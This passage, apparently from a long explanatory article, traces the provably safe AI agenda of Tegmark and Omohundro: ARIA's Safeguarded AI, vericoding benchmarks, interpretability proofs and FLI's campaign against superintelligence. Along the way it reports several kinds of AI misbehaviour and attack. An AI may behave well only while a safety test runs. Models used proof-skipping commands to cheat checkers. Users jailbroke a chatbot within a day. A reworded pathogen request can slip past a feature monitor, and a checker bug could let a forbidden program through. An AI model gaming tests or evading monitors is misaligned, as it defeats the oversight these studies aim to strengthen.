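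Even a correct proof has to describe the machine actually in use. Dickson asked how the owner of a synthesizer could know that its circuits matched the ones in the proof and had no manufacturing defect or backdoor. Someone using a chatbot over the internet could not check this. He concluded that such proofs would need constant physical inspections, which AI companies would probably resist and which would create their own security risks.

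Tegmark and Omohundro knew that hardware was a weak point. They describe an attack in which someone adds a tiny hidden component to a chip during manufacturing. A rare instruction gradually charges the component until it gives the attacker control. They propose provably protected factories, and sensors that detect tampering and erase a device's secret keys. These would make attacks harder, but an intruder could easily disable a device by setting off its sensors.

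Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety. He also thinks that building only verified tools, instead of generally capable AI, is uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that verification will take less effort with repetition, since a good specification and verifier can serve many systems, whereas testers have to start again with each new model. Another commenter on Dickson's essay wrote that chip designers often prove small parts correct but still test the complete design with random inputs, and that in one 2023 project it took 7.5 hours of computing to verify a single kind of division.

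Some developers could ignore the rules even if compliance became easier, so Tegmark and Omohundro want every maker of powerful chips to build hardware that will not run unproved code. They compare this to drug approval, an analogy Tegmark later used in his political campaigning. The plan would require worldwide agreement and replacing a great many existing chips, and an advance in mathematics would not bring about either.

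Dickson doubted that AI would solve the modelling problems in time. He agreed that it would probably help with finding proofs, but physicists and biologists had already spent decades on the models. He thought AI as capable as a human expert might not be enough to complete them, and if they required a superintelligence, they would be ready only after the danger had arrived. By early 2025 Omohundro was more optimistic. After the release of R1 and o3, two models trained to reason at length, he expected that AI able to prove theorems and produce verified software and hardware would soon be powerful and widely available.

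### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, committed £59 million to testing the idea in practice. The programme, called Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. Dalrymple wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks a proof before allowing an action.

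The original plan had three parts: tools for writing world models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce AI that could use the tools, and practical applications. Nine British teams received funding for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in the medicine supply chain and built mathematical models of how it operates.

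In late 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the machine learning part just before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new leading model had been more capable than he expected. He thought companies would soon produce many of the necessary abilities anyway, and said he would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools. In spring 2026, after almost three years in charge, Dalrymple handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who had co-written the 2024 paper with him, and became its technical adviser.

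In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann wrote that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She decided to concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for applications such as energy grids but let existing projects finish. Dalrymple's team had hoped that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. ARIA now considers that hope disproved, which weakens the original plan because anyone can download an open model and run it without a gatekeeper.

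Computer security suits formal verification well. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* points out that a defender has to protect every way in, while an attacker needs only one sufficient chain of flaws. A proof that covers every possible input removes some of the attacker's advantage. In an earlier DARPA programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. The obstacle then was the human labor that verification required, which AI may now reduce.

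ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is also accepting further proposals until 31 October 2026, with awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can raise their aims as AI improves. Some of the theoretical projects have closed, while others continue, including one led by Alessandro Abate of Oxford on certifying AI agents. Abate also worked on the 2024 paper. The programme will end in late 2027.

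Omohundro's prediction about AI and proof has held up well: progress was fast enough to make part of the programme unnecessary. But the programme has moved towards software, where the world model is simplest, and that is close to what Dickson thought formal verification could realistically offer. Ammann still hopes to extend it to medical devices, power grids and scientific models later.

She also leaves open two questions that critics had raised. People who receive a proof need a good reason to believe that it applies to the system they are actually using. And although her approach does not require blind trust in AI, she writes that its benefits still depend on how aligned and reliable the AI is. This qualifies the 2023 argument that a proof is equally good whatever the intentions of the AI that produced it.

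The programme shows that a public agency took the general approach seriously. It is weaker evidence of Tegmark's own influence, because it came from a plan Dalrymple had spent years developing.

### Whether proof is the only path

ARIA's work doesn't depend on Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim that proof is the only way to control AI. They based that claim partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his better-known incompleteness theorem. According to the completeness theorem, a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the assumptions. A computer has a finite number of states, so in principle one could list every state it can reach. If none of them breaks a safety rule, the list is a proof that the computer follows the rule. So if no proof exists, some reachable state must break the rule, and a hostile superintelligence might find that state.

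The theorem is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that people will have the proof. A computer with just 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a system could be safe yet have no proof short enough to write down. Failing to find a proof is therefore not evidence of a flaw. The theorem also applies only to the formal description of the computer, not to the physical machine.

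Their better argument is that without a proof, people have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. An AI might recognize a safety test and behave well until it is over. Testing can also miss flaws when nobody is trying to deceive the testers. Dalrymple and colleagues noted that OpenAI had spent months evaluating its chatbot, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release.

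Tegmark and Omohundro claim in their abstract that their approach is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". If a guarantee means a mathematical proof, this is nearly true by definition. The subtitle, "the only path to controllable AGI", is a much larger claim, because people control many dangerous technologies without such a guarantee. To support it, Tegmark and Omohundro would have to show that no combination of testing, monitoring, restricted access and partial proofs could make the risk acceptably small, and they don't show this.

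Dalrymple and colleagues offer bridges as a comparison. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 percent. Engineers achieved this with calculations, tests and safety margins, without proving that any bridge could never fall. Tegmark and Omohundro could answer that a bridge does not look for its own weakest point, as a hostile superintelligence would. The case for requiring proof therefore depends largely on whether people expect to face such an adversary or can avoid building one.

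The 2024 paper is more moderate, although its abstract still describes the approach as necessary. In the discussion, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend several complementary kinds of research, including ordinary testing, and accept that theirs may not be the only route to a guarantee. They think verified sensors, remote off switches and secure software could be worth having even if the most ambitious proposals fail. Tegmark co-authored the paper, which came out eight months after the manifesto.

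## Attempts to produce the proofs, 2024 to 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro had described two ways to turn what a neural network has learned into code that comes with a proof. An AI could extract the algorithm from the network's weights, or a language model could write a new program and its proof. Researchers tried both between 2024 and 2026. Extraction has worked only for tiny networks, while AI has become very good at writing proofs about ordinary software.

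### From a recurrent network to a Python program

*Opening the AI black box* (2024) presented MIPS, a method that turns a trained network into a short Python program without human help. Eric Michaud, Isaac Liao, Vedang Lad and Ziming Liu contributed equally, and Tegmark was the senior author. The paper cited the 2023 manifesto and gave provably safe AI as the ultimate goal.

They worked with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory between steps. At step i, the network combines its old memory with the new input x, then computes an output y from the updated memory h:

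hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), yᵢ = g(hᵢ).

Both f and g are small neural networks. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right. The weights still look random, because one can rotate or stretch the memory and reverse the change in the next calculation without affecting any output. MIPS uses this freedom to simplify the weights, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For a network that adds the last five numbers, the extracted program then stored five numbers and added them, whereas the program extracted without this simplification was full of constants such as 198 and 483.

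The next step is to work out what the memory contains. For a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded memory states fell into four tight clusters, enough to represent two bits. MIPS tried every way of assigning bits to clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program. One bit turned out to be the digit to write down, and the other the carry. If the two numbers have digits c and d in some column and the carry is b, then

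digit = b ⊕ c ⊕ d, new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0,

where ⊕ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the usual school method of adding column by column.

Memories that store whole numbers form an evenly spaced grid instead. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once MIPS has translated the memory into bits or whole numbers, it looks for formulas for f and g, partly with the brute-force search from AI Feynman. Michaud and colleagues also used the verification language Dafny to prove that the extracted adder works for all binary numbers, including ones outside the test set. This took them from a black box to a proved program, although they had to do the proof by hand and the algorithm was already a standard textbook one.

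MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to guess each program from examples, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4 Turbo saw a pair of ten-item lists for each task, while the networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples. MIPS's failures are more informative because Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks that their networks learned perfectly, so in the other 30 cases the network had a working algorithm that MIPS failed to extract. These tasks included addition in bases 3 to 7 and keeping track of the largest number so far.

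Michaud and colleagues identified two main causes of failure. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the table of memory states, so no simple formula fitted. Other networks stored information as a continuous quantity, which MIPS could not handle. The search for bits also quickly becomes impractical as their number grows, because b bits give 2ᵇ clusters and (2ᵇ)! ways to label them. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. The largest memory in the benchmark held 81 numbers, whereas the largest Llama 2 model keeps 8,192 for every token. They left transformers and larger networks to future work. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), which cites their work, applies program synthesis to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

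### Proving how accurate a small transformer is

Another approach is to prove something about a network without changing it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They wanted to prove that each network's average accuracy was at least a given figure. The networks' actual accuracy averaged 99.92 percent.

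The obvious proof is to run the network on every possible input. There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can do it. If each input had eight numbers instead of four, there would be about 281 trillion. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works.

Gross and colleagues found that the networks give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to one that is smaller by 1, and then copy whatever they attend to. The order of the numbers has little effect. A proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Further shortcuts replace parts of the calculation with simpler approximations.

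| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Handle groups of those sequences together | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% |
| Also simplify the direct path from input to output | 2²¹ (2 million) | 61.0% |

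Proving the 95 percent accuracy guarantee takes about four million times less computation than running every input. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points, and some cruder proofs guaranteed less than a thousandth of one percent, far below the 1.6 percent accuracy of guessing.

The guarantees shrink because no explanation of a network is complete. Small parts of the calculation look like noise, and a proof must assume they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose there are 100 such parts and each can shift the result by 1 in either direction. If they are independent, they will typically shift it by about 10 in total, but the proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues consider this the key challenge for the method, and it gets harder as networks gain components.

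They also tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. An interpretability researcher with no interest in provably safe AI could still use proofs to test explanations in this way. The results are very limited as safety guarantees. "Output the largest number" is an exact specification, and nobody has one for what a chatbot should do.

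### Guarantees for explanations

Two papers from 2026 use formal methods to check interpretability itself. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers hold responsible for some behavior, and they usually test it by comparing it with the full network on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted the two to agree on a whole continuous range of inputs Z:

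‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Here f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit with everything else held fixed, and δ is the largest difference they allow between the two outputs. They joined the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then used existing verification software to prove that the outputs never differ by more than δ.

They also showed how a circuit can look minimal when it isn't. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and should output x₂. A researcher finds a circuit with three units, whose values are x₂, x₁ and x₁, combined with the ⊕ operation from the adder. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit gives the right answer. Removing any one unit makes the answer wrong, so all three seem necessary, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a single unit that still gives the right answer. Hadad and colleagues defined four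 increasingly strict meanings of "minimal" and matched them to search algorithms. In tests on standard vision models, circuits found by ordinary sampling methods stopped matching the network after even infinitesimal changes to the input.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined sparse autoencoders and similar networks that researchers use as readable stand-ins for parts of a language model. In one example, a safety monitor that reads the active features would block a request about growing a pathogen culture. Slightly rewording the request makes the features suggest workplace culture instead, and the monitor would let it through.

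To measure this, they compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording a sentence, dividing the number that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym gave an average overlap of 0.37, and having another model rephrase the sentence gave 0.13. The overlaps for Gemma 2 were much higher, at 0.78 and 0.54. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next token after 21 percent of the single-word replacements.

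Such tests find failures but cannot rule out worse ones. Ladner and Althoff therefore built a region containing the possible rewordings of a sentence and proved an upper limit on the autoencoder's error anywhere inside it. The error grew in later layers. Retraining GPT-2's autoencoder at one layer with verification in mind cut the proven limit by about 90 percent, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay the same. Their software could not follow a region through the whole model, so they had to build a new one at each layer. Neither paper's introduction cites Tegmark. Guy Katz, one of Hadad's coauthors, had published on verifying neural networks in 2017, six years before the manifesto.

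### Vericoding

Tegmark's collaborators use *vericoding* to mean having AI write code together with a machine-checked proof that the code meets a given specification. They contrast it with vibe coding, in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and accepts whatever the AI writes.

For a function that sorts a list, requiring only that the output be in order leaves the empty-list loophole. A proper specification for an input a and an output b has two parts:

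- b[i] ≤ b[j] whenever i < j
- every value occurs as many times in b as in a.

An AI might write a program that takes the items one at a time and inserts each in its proper place. For the proof, it needs an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout. In this case, the statement is that the new list is in order and contains exactly the items taken so far. This is true at the start, when the list is empty. If inserting one more item keeps it true, it must still be true when no items remain, and then b meets both conditions.

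Tegmark's group began with an easier task, in which the program already exists and the AI only supplies invariants and other hints. They built DafnyBench, with Chloe Loughridge as first author. It contains more than 750 programs and about 53,000 lines of code, and the best model in 2024 succeeded on 68 percent of the programs, according to FQxI's *Open-Source Tool Using AI to Check Code from Max Tegmark and colleagues* (2024).

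A year later, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presented a much larger test, with 12,504 specifications in three languages. Dafny and Verus, which is for programs written in Rust, use an automatic solver that fills in much of the proof, while Lean requires more of the proof to be written out. The researchers tested nine models, giving each one five attempts on most tasks and showing it the checker's error messages after each failure. The table gives the share of tasks solved, excluding a set of Lean tasks with weak specifications that the researchers reported separately.

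| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.9% | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.1% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.6% | 19.9% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 24.1% | 10.9% |
| Grok Code | 53.0% | 15.5% | 4.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 42.0% | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2% | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.2% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
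| Solved by at least one | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The paper's abstract and Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* give only the bottom row, so a casual reader could easily overestimate what one model could do. The reported rise on DafnyBench from 68 to 96 percent could mislead in the same way, because it compares one model's score with the combined score of several. The best single model reached 89 percent, which is still a large improvement.

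Bursuc and colleagues rejected answers that cheated, for example by using commands that make the checker accept a step without proof. They also inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand. About 9 percent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 percent had specifications that a language model had translated badly from one of the other languages. In roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had correctly solved a different problem from the one intended. The empty-list loophole was therefore a practical problem even in a benchmark that specialists had assembled.

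Eight of the thirteen authors work at the Beneficial AI Foundation, and the other five, including Tegmark, are at MIT. Tegmark is listed last, usually the senior author's position. In a job advertisement for a scientist to work with him, the foundation described its core idea as replacing untrusted neural networks with "AI-written verified code implementing machine-learned algorithms and knowledge", which is almost the same as the 2023 plan. The foundation's current projects are more conventional. In slides from 2026, Tegmark presented its effort to use Lean to verify curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library written in Rust. The foundation is also building tools that let many people work on such a project together, including a map that shows each function's dependencies and whether it has a proof.

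### Higher scores and harder tests

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same 77 classic algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3 percent in Dafny, while the reported rates were 24.7 percent in Verus and 7.8 percent in Lean. None of the researchers had worked on the 2025 benchmark, but they adopted its term, vericoding.

By October 2026, AI agents that could run the checker themselves did far better in Lean. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that they solved 93 to 100 of 100 software verification tasks without special tools. Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 at its highest effort setting and 99 at its lowest. The tasks differ from those in AlgoVeri, so the scores are not directly comparable. The software around a model also matters a great deal. Given the same Lean tools,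 GPT-5.6 Sol solved 100 tasks in one coding program and 70 in another. The 2025 tests allowed only five attempts per task, so they probably understated what those models could do.

Researchers have responded with more realistic tests. A thesis by one of the vericoding researchers, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), points out that DafnyBench does not test whether a model can repair a bad specification or work within a large project. *Vero* (2026) covers entire software repositories and counts only complete solutions, because a model could otherwise earn points on easy specifications while its program violated a hard one. *P³* (2026) introduces tasks based on existing libraries, with specifications that relate several functions to one another.

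VeriContest, published in May 2026, deals directly with bad specifications. It has 946 programming problems, and one of its tasks is to write a specification from a description in ordinary language. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) explains that each problem comes with correct examples and deliberately altered ones that a good specification must reject. For sorting, an altered example might have an empty output. These tests can expose loopholes but cannot prove that none remain.

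### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest practical result came from outside Tegmark's group. In October 2026 Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which looks for bugs by running programs on enormous numbers of generated inputs. For 239 of the project's test programs, Claude proved that the compiled code exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). In some cases Claude first had to fix a bug. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger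 scale* (2026) reports that some of these bugs had gone undetected for years.

The usual comparison is with seL4, the operating system kernel that Tegmark and Omohundro had cited. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Claude wrote 900 times as many lines, but line counts are a poor guide to value. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification says, whereas Claude proved that certain programs do not crash. That is a much weaker property, since even a sorting function that always returned an empty list would have it.

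The weaker property is almost the same for every program, so nobody had to write a separate description of what each of the 123 libraries should do. This is a large part of why the method could cover so many. The proofs also depend on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor, and they cover the test programs rather than every way an application might use a library. Even so, ruling out memory errors for whole classes of input is valuable, because attackers commonly use such errors to take over computers.

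Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal helped write the Anthropic report, for which they had a neural network prove things about other software. Two years earlier, they had led the work on proving the accuracy of tiny transformers.

### Which of the 2023 forecasts came true

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that their plan would "soon be technically feasible" with the help of advanced AI. They were right about AI's ability to find proofs. In September 2026, Claude completed the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

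They were also right that people could use such proofs without trusting or understanding the AI that wrote them. No one will read the proof's 180 million lines, but users of the libraries have to trust the checker, the model of the processor and the statement that Claude proved, all of which are far smaller.

But there has been little progress toward controlling AI, which was the plan's purpose. Claude is itself an unverified neural network. The closest these projects have come to a proof about an AI's own behavior is the accuracy guarantee for networks that pick the largest of four numbers. No one has replaced a language model with readable code, so the claim that this would not reduce performance remains untested beyond toy problems.

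Verified software could still help contain a dangerous AI by removing some of the bugs it might use to break into a computer. It would not stop an AI from misusing access that its owner had given it. Preventing that requires a specification of acceptable behavior, which better theorem proving does not provide.

### A family tree of mathematics

Tegmark used the same tools for a different purpose in his solo paper of November 2026, where he returned to the mathematical structures of his cosmology years. He defined 88 structures and built a family tree of 65 theories that describe them. A structure, in his sense, is one or more sets of elements with functions on them, and the names of the elements do not matter. For example, the hours on a four-hour clock form the same structure whether one calls them 0, 1, 2 and 3 or north, east, south and west.

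For a small structure, he can list the result of every operation in a table. For an infinite one, such as the whole numbers, he uses short programs in MLISP, a language he created around 2018. It has nine commands, each a single character. MLISP represents numbers as nested pairs, so 1 is (0,0) and 2 is (0,(0,0)). The program for subtraction, i − j, is *jibjbfid*. It returns i if j is zero. Otherwise it reduces both numbers by 1 and starts again, so 3 − 1 becomes 2 − 0, which is 2.

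He also counted the possible operations that combine two elements of a three-element set. There are 19,683 possible tables, which reduce to 3,330 structures when the elements' names are ignored. Only 411 remain if two structures also count as the same when each operation can be built by repeatedly applying the other. He thinks this last count may be new.

Tegmark organized the tree without AI, starting in 1996, but OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code helped with the Lean proofs. Lean then checked the definitions, the main theorems and the links between structures and theories. He and Omohundro had recommended this division of labor, in which AI can write proofs but does not decide whether they are valid. He did not define the structures in Lean itself because he wanted to rely on as little software as possible. One reason he gave for caution was a recently discovered bug in Lean that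 made it possible to prove false statements. If the checker guarding a powerful AI had a similar bug, the AI could run a forbidden program with an apparently valid proof.

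## The campaign against superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began as a group of volunteers who brought AI researchers together. By 2026 it was a campaigning organization with more than 35 full-time staff, including a liaison to American religious groups and an organizer who works with trade unions. FLI's *Our people* lists Tegmark as founder and chair and Anthony Aguirre as president and chief executive, though FLI still called Tegmark president in its October 2025 publicity. The page also includes an older statement by FLI that the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to support safety research. That was roughly FLI's position in 2015, but in October 2025 it asked governments to prohibit superintelligence.

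### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute still had projects for experts. Its *AI Safety Index* grades the leading AI companies twice a year on the US school scale. The fourth edition came out in July 2026 and covered nine companies.

FLI's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Most of the evidence comes from public documents, and the companies can add to it by answering a 35-question survey. Seven outside reviewers then grade the domains they know about, from A+ (4.3 points) down to F (0). Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain grades.

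| Company | Overall grade | Score | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Existential safety | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
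| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | – | F | No |

The letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. The choice of domains matters more. Existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people, counts for a sixth of the total, and every company scored badly on it. Without that domain, Anthropic would have scored about 2.9, a B-.

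The reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems came close to a danger threshold. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced some of its binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it did not promise to follow alone. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they wanted the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three wanted their competitors, including those in China, to stop at the same time and on terms that everyone could check. Tegmark had argued in 2023 that no company could leave the race by itself.

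Some reviewers also thought the companies relied too much on interpretability and on reading a model's written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". That criticism applies to the probes Tegmark's own group helped develop, which may reveal that a model represents a statement as false but do not by themselves stop the model from acting on it.

FLI picked the reviewers, who include Sharon Li, a program chair of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and Stuart Russell, Tegmark's ally since 2014. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautioned that several of the reviewers share FLI's worries about advanced AI. A panel that considered extinction far-fetched might have graded existential safety more leniently or refused to grade it. FLI also counts a company's cooperation with FLI in its favor, which mixes assessing companies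 with recruiting them. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether the company answered FLI's survey and whether anyone there endorsed FLI's 2025 statement against superintelligence. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, those two would make up only a thirtieth of the overall grade, but they could have decided the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which finished 0.01 points apart. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither.

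Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the Index penalizes open models. It told Axios that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. The complaint has some force, because one indicator is whether a company prevents others from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But openness does not explain why Mistral had no published safety framework two years after promising one at the 2024 summit in Seoul.

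Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. As evidence, he said that more than half of them had answered it, when at first there was hardly any interest. But FLI had also counted five participants in the previous edition, and xAI failed to respond for the first time since the Index began. Taking part shows that a company cares how it looks in the ranking, but FLI has not published evidence on whether any company has changed a safety practice because of a grade.

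### A shared research agenda

The other project for experts was a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, where Tegmark joined researchers from universities, companies and government institutes. They agreed on a list of priorities, the Singapore Consensus, which divides technical safety research into three areas: assessing a system's risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the outset, and controlling them once they are in use. The second area includes the specification and verification problems that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had described ten years earlier.

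American and Chinese researchers could both support such a list because it did not require either country to slow down. In that respect it resembled FLI's 2015 letter more than the 2023 call for a pause. Also in 2025, Tegmark's group estimated how oversight weakens as a system becomes more capable than its overseer. He called on companies to calculate their odds of losing control of superintelligence before building it.

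### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and once the plan had "strong public buy-in". A researcher who had signed it explained in Asia Times that the 2023 letter had asked for a temporary pause, while the new statement was an unequivocal call for a global ban.

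Russell, who also signed, disagreed with that description. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Both readings are possible. The prohibition would work like a safety standard if researchers could meet the first condition in five years, but it would be permanent if nobody can ever show that a superintelligence is controllable. People who disagreed about how hard the problem is could therefore sign the same statement.

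The first condition also gives machine learning researchers considerable power, since a scientific consensus would have to include them. But FLI did not specify who would decide that a consensus existed, or how large a minority could dissent. A consensus is also a lower standard than the one Tegmark set in 2023, when he and Steve Omohundro argued that only a mathematical proof would be enough.

It is not entirely clear even what the signatories want to prohibit. The statement's own page defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but the wording in FLI's announcement, as Hardin reports it, is "most cognitive tasks". A system that surpassed every human in science, programming and law but was poor at judging social situations might be illegal under the second definition but not under the first. A petition can leave this open,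 but a regulator would need to settle it to decide whether a company may start a training run.

### Who signed and who did not

Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton were among the first signatories. Hinton's name was the most significant change from 2023, when he refused to sign the pause letter because he expected Chinese developers to carry on regardless. This time the prominent signatories also included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in China, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Their signatures do not bind Chinese companies, but they make it harder to dismiss the idea as an American one that nobody in China would consider.

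Few employees of the companies that would have to stop were known to have signed. By June 2026 FLI had found six current employees of Anthropic who had signed, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, none of them in the corporate leadership. It found none at Meta, although it had mentioned signatories from Meta in its newsletter soon after the launch. They may have left, as the later count covers only current staff. The fifteen signatories are a tiny share of the workforce at the three leading companies. Other employees may agree but stay silent, because signing means publicly asking for a ban on their employer's main goal.

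The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but none of them signed this one. Neither did Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter. A missing name does not show that someone considered the statement and rejected it, but the same pattern appeared with FLI's earlier letters, where leaders who would agree that AI is dangerous were much less willing to endorse a limit on building it.

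One chief executive, Peng Zhang of the Chinese company Z.ai, did sign, but the Index's reviewers failed Z.ai on existential safety the following summer. They found that it had published no safety framework and left the matter to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity".

Signatories from outside the field got most of the attention. They included Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. FLI reported almost 65,000 signatures in its newsletter soon after the release and later counted 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The later total is about twice the number the pause letter attracted. Because anyone could sign, it measures FLI's public reach rather than the opinion of researchers.

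### What the poll found

FLI published a poll alongside the statement. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that 64 percent of the 2,000 American adults surveyed thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it. In the same poll, 73 percent wanted robust regulation and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development.

Tegmark summed this up by saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that claim. He reached 95 percent by subtracting the 5 percent who liked the status quo, but people who did not choose that answer may have had no opinion, or may have wanted light regulation and fast progress. The 64 percent figure is the relevant one, and it is a clear majority. However, it does not show the "strong public buy-in" that FLI wants before anyone lifts a ban, or strong public support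 for the ban itself, because many respondents had probably never thought about superintelligence before the poll.

### Objections to a ban

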